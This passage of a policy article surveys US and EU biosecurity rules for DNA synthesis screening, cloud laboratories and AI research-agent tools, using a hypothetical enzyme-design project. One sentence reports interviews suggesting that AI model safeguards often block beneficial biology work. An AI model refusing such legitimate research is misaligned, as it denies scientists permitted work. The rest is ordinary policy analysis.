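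The House bill with the same aim is much newer. It was introduced on 31 August and referred to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them.

H.R. 3029 has advanced furthest, probably because it requires the least of industry. Representative Brian Babin stressed in the House debate that the bill "does not create a new regulatory regime" (Congressional Record, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2026). It would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work from 2027 to 2031. The Senate received the bill on 21 July, the last action BillTrack50 lists.

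None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed will expire when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and has to go through committee again. H.R. 3029 would also need a second House vote. NTI wants a combined bill to become law early in the new Congress.

### The June letter and the objections

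On 3 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, former officials and DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. GEN published the text in *Open Letter* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, lists Nobel laureates among the signatories in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Wentzel, another organiser, described the goal to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) of Fortune as "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", and hoped Congress would now pass the Senate bill.

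The AI companies give up little by supporting the proposal, since another industry would pay for the screening. A law on DNA orders might even reduce the pressure for stricter rules on AI models. The manufacturers' signatures are better evidence that the proposal is workable. Executives from Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed, and both companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has promoted voluntary screening since 2009, according to Quartz (2026).

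But companies that already screen also stand to gain from a law that makes their competitors screen too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks. For example, a large provider might favour a standard that its software already meets but that a small competitor would struggle to afford.

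Another objection is the burden on laboratories. Esvelt expects the November policy to create a great deal of extra work for biosafety staff. The Senate bill is meant to limit the burden by allowing faster review for universities and other established institutions, exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks, and offering providers technical help with ambiguous orders. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which supports the bill, notes that many leading US companies already follow such standards. This suggests that large companies can afford screening, but it is weaker evidence about small ones.

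Some people also worry that regulation will drive business abroad, but AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues the opposite. Companies that screen now compete with others that save money by not screening, and a rule for the whole US market would remove that disadvantage at home. The argument is weaker for exports, which NTI also wants the law to cover, because US providers could still lose orders to foreign companies that don't have to screen. Hopkins suggests that access to the large US market may persuade foreign providers to adopt screening anyway.

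Another criticism is that the bill may not do enough. Teran reports that analysts doubt whether comparing orders with lists of known threats will remain adequate as AI design tools improve, and recommend exploring tools that predict what a sequence does. The Senate bill already includes research on such tools. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that participation must become mandatory and the technology must improve. It also supports California's Assembly Bill 1864, which would impose similar requirements there. The June letter favors one national standard over a different rule in each state.

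### What the EU has proposed

For most of Avvenire's readers, European law matters more. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. Most of it is meant to help the biotechnology industry grow, but its biosecurity provisions would require companies that sell synthetic DNA of concern or benchtop synthesizers to screen for dangerous sequences and check that their customers have a legitimate need.

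The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before the proposal can become law. As an EU regulation, it would then apply directly in Italy. Until then, each supplier decides whether and how to screen an Italian laboratory's order. CFG's *Introducing the Emerging biotechnology atlas*, a guide for European policymakers, describes the lack of universal, binding standards for DNA providers as a tangible risk.

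The European proposal has one clear advantage over the White House policy because it would not depend on who funds the customer. A small Italian company and a public university would face the same check. American law may affect European suppliers first, because the Senate bill would cover any that sell to US customers.

### Who has to check a harmless project?

Suppose a food scientist wants a version of lactase, the enzyme used to make lactose-free milk, that works at refrigerator temperature. The scientist gives the job to an OpenClaw agent that has LabClaw installed and runs on a commercial model. The agent designs 20 variants. A cloud laboratory buys the DNA, makes the enzymes and measures how well each one works.

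| Party | What law or government policy requires | Voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Risk assessments for the most capable models in the EU, published safety plans in California | Refusing requests, closing accounts, limiting access to some models |
| Runtime (OpenClaw) | Few duties specific to AI or biology | Scanning skills on its marketplace |
| Skill library (LabClaw) | Apparently none specific to AI or biology | Precautions in some skill files |
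| Cloud laboratory | General laboratory safety rules | Checking customers and experiments, at some companies |
| DNA provider | Verified screening, if it wants to supply federally funded US laboratories from October 2027 | Screening orders and customers, at many large companies |

The model provider has the most legal duties of the three software parties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists help with biological weapons among these risks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither law requires a provider to review a lactase project. The provider decides which biology questions its model will answer, and Teran's interviews suggest that its safeguards often block beneficial work.

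OpenClaw's position is less clear because a runtime becomes an AI system once it has a model to run. The AI Act mostly exempts free and open-source systems, unless they fall into categories such as high-risk uses. Enzyme design for food research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act probably imposes few or no obligations on OpenClaw for this use.

### Does any law reach LabClaw?

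The EU AI Act probably does not cover LabClaw directly. The Act applies to AI systems, which infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and to general-purpose AI models. LabClaw is a collection of text files, which by itself is neither. The Act also has an exemption that seems to fit LabClaw well. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems normally have to give the system's maker the information and help it needs, but people who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty.

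The exemption would not protect a company that built a regulated product with LabClaw. If a firm used the skills for reading medical scans in diagnostic software, it would have to meet the rules for medical devices and, where they apply, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It could not pass those duties back to LabClaw's makers, even if an error came from a faulty instruction in one of their files.

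In the United States, SB 53 applies to companies that train very large models, and LabClaw's makers did not train one to produce the library. The Senate screening bill covers companies that sell DNA, RNA or the equipment to make them, so it would not cover code or instructions for a pipetting robot. The November policy will affect laboratories at Stanford and Princeton when they buy DNA with federal funding, but it does not regulate the software they publish.

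Another federal policy, from July 2026, covers high-risk research in the life sciences. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, according to Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, the policy makes scientists, their employers and their funders responsible for assessing and disclosing such work. A university might therefore have to assess a dangerous project that used LabClaw. Publishing instructions for using public databases probably would not count as high-risk research by itself.

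H.R. 3029 comes closest to addressing tools like LabClaw. It would have NIST develop best practices for managing risks in engineering biology, including risks from the use of AI. NIST could, for instance, recommend that a skill library name a person to receive safety reports. But the advice would be voluntary, and LabClaw's makers could name such a person now.

General law still applies to everyone involved. Developing a biological weapon is a crime in the United States whether or not the person used a research agent. A law restricting the publication of ordinary scientific instructions would be much harder to defend, because the Constitution protects speech and the tools' public manuals contain the same information.

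### Customer checks at cloud laboratories

No law described here specifically requires a cloud laboratory to check who its customers are. Emerald Cloud Lab vets both users and experiments by choice. The government's voluntary guidance on synthetic DNA recommends checks on everyone who receives a sequence of concern, so a cloud laboratory following it would also check any customer for whom it obtained one.

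Proposals to go further are still fairly general. Righetti and colleagues, whose GovAI article warned about coding agents, recommend more oversight of cloud laboratories. Monrad and colleagues have announced a programme that will start with automated laboratories, contract research companies, and suppliers of certain biological materials. They have not yet published a rule for the laboratories, but they expect to learn from DNA screening how to check customers without making access too difficult. They also want better ways to report signs of misuse to law enforcement.

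These ideas would affect the lactase project differently. A customer check would happen once, when the scientist opened an account, and would take little effort for someone at an established university. A start-up might need to provide more documents. The check would discourage anonymous misuse, but would not show what a verified customer's agent later asked the laboratory to do.

Reviewing each experiment would fill that gap but would be more burdensome. Reporting to law enforcement would add little work for the lactase customer unless something looked wrong, but a mistaken report could seriously harm an innocent scientist. Under the Senate bill, some of the customer information that DNA providers submit is exempt from public-records requests, and a rule for cloud laboratories would need to protect unpublished designs in a similar way.

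The right balance depends on what the laboratory can do. Teran reports that most cloud laboratories can automate particular workflows but can't handle the range of tasks a human researcher can. A company that only measures enzymes could approve its standard tests in advance and focus its review on the customer and the protein. If agents could also write new procedures, customers would probably have to pay for a qualified person to review them.
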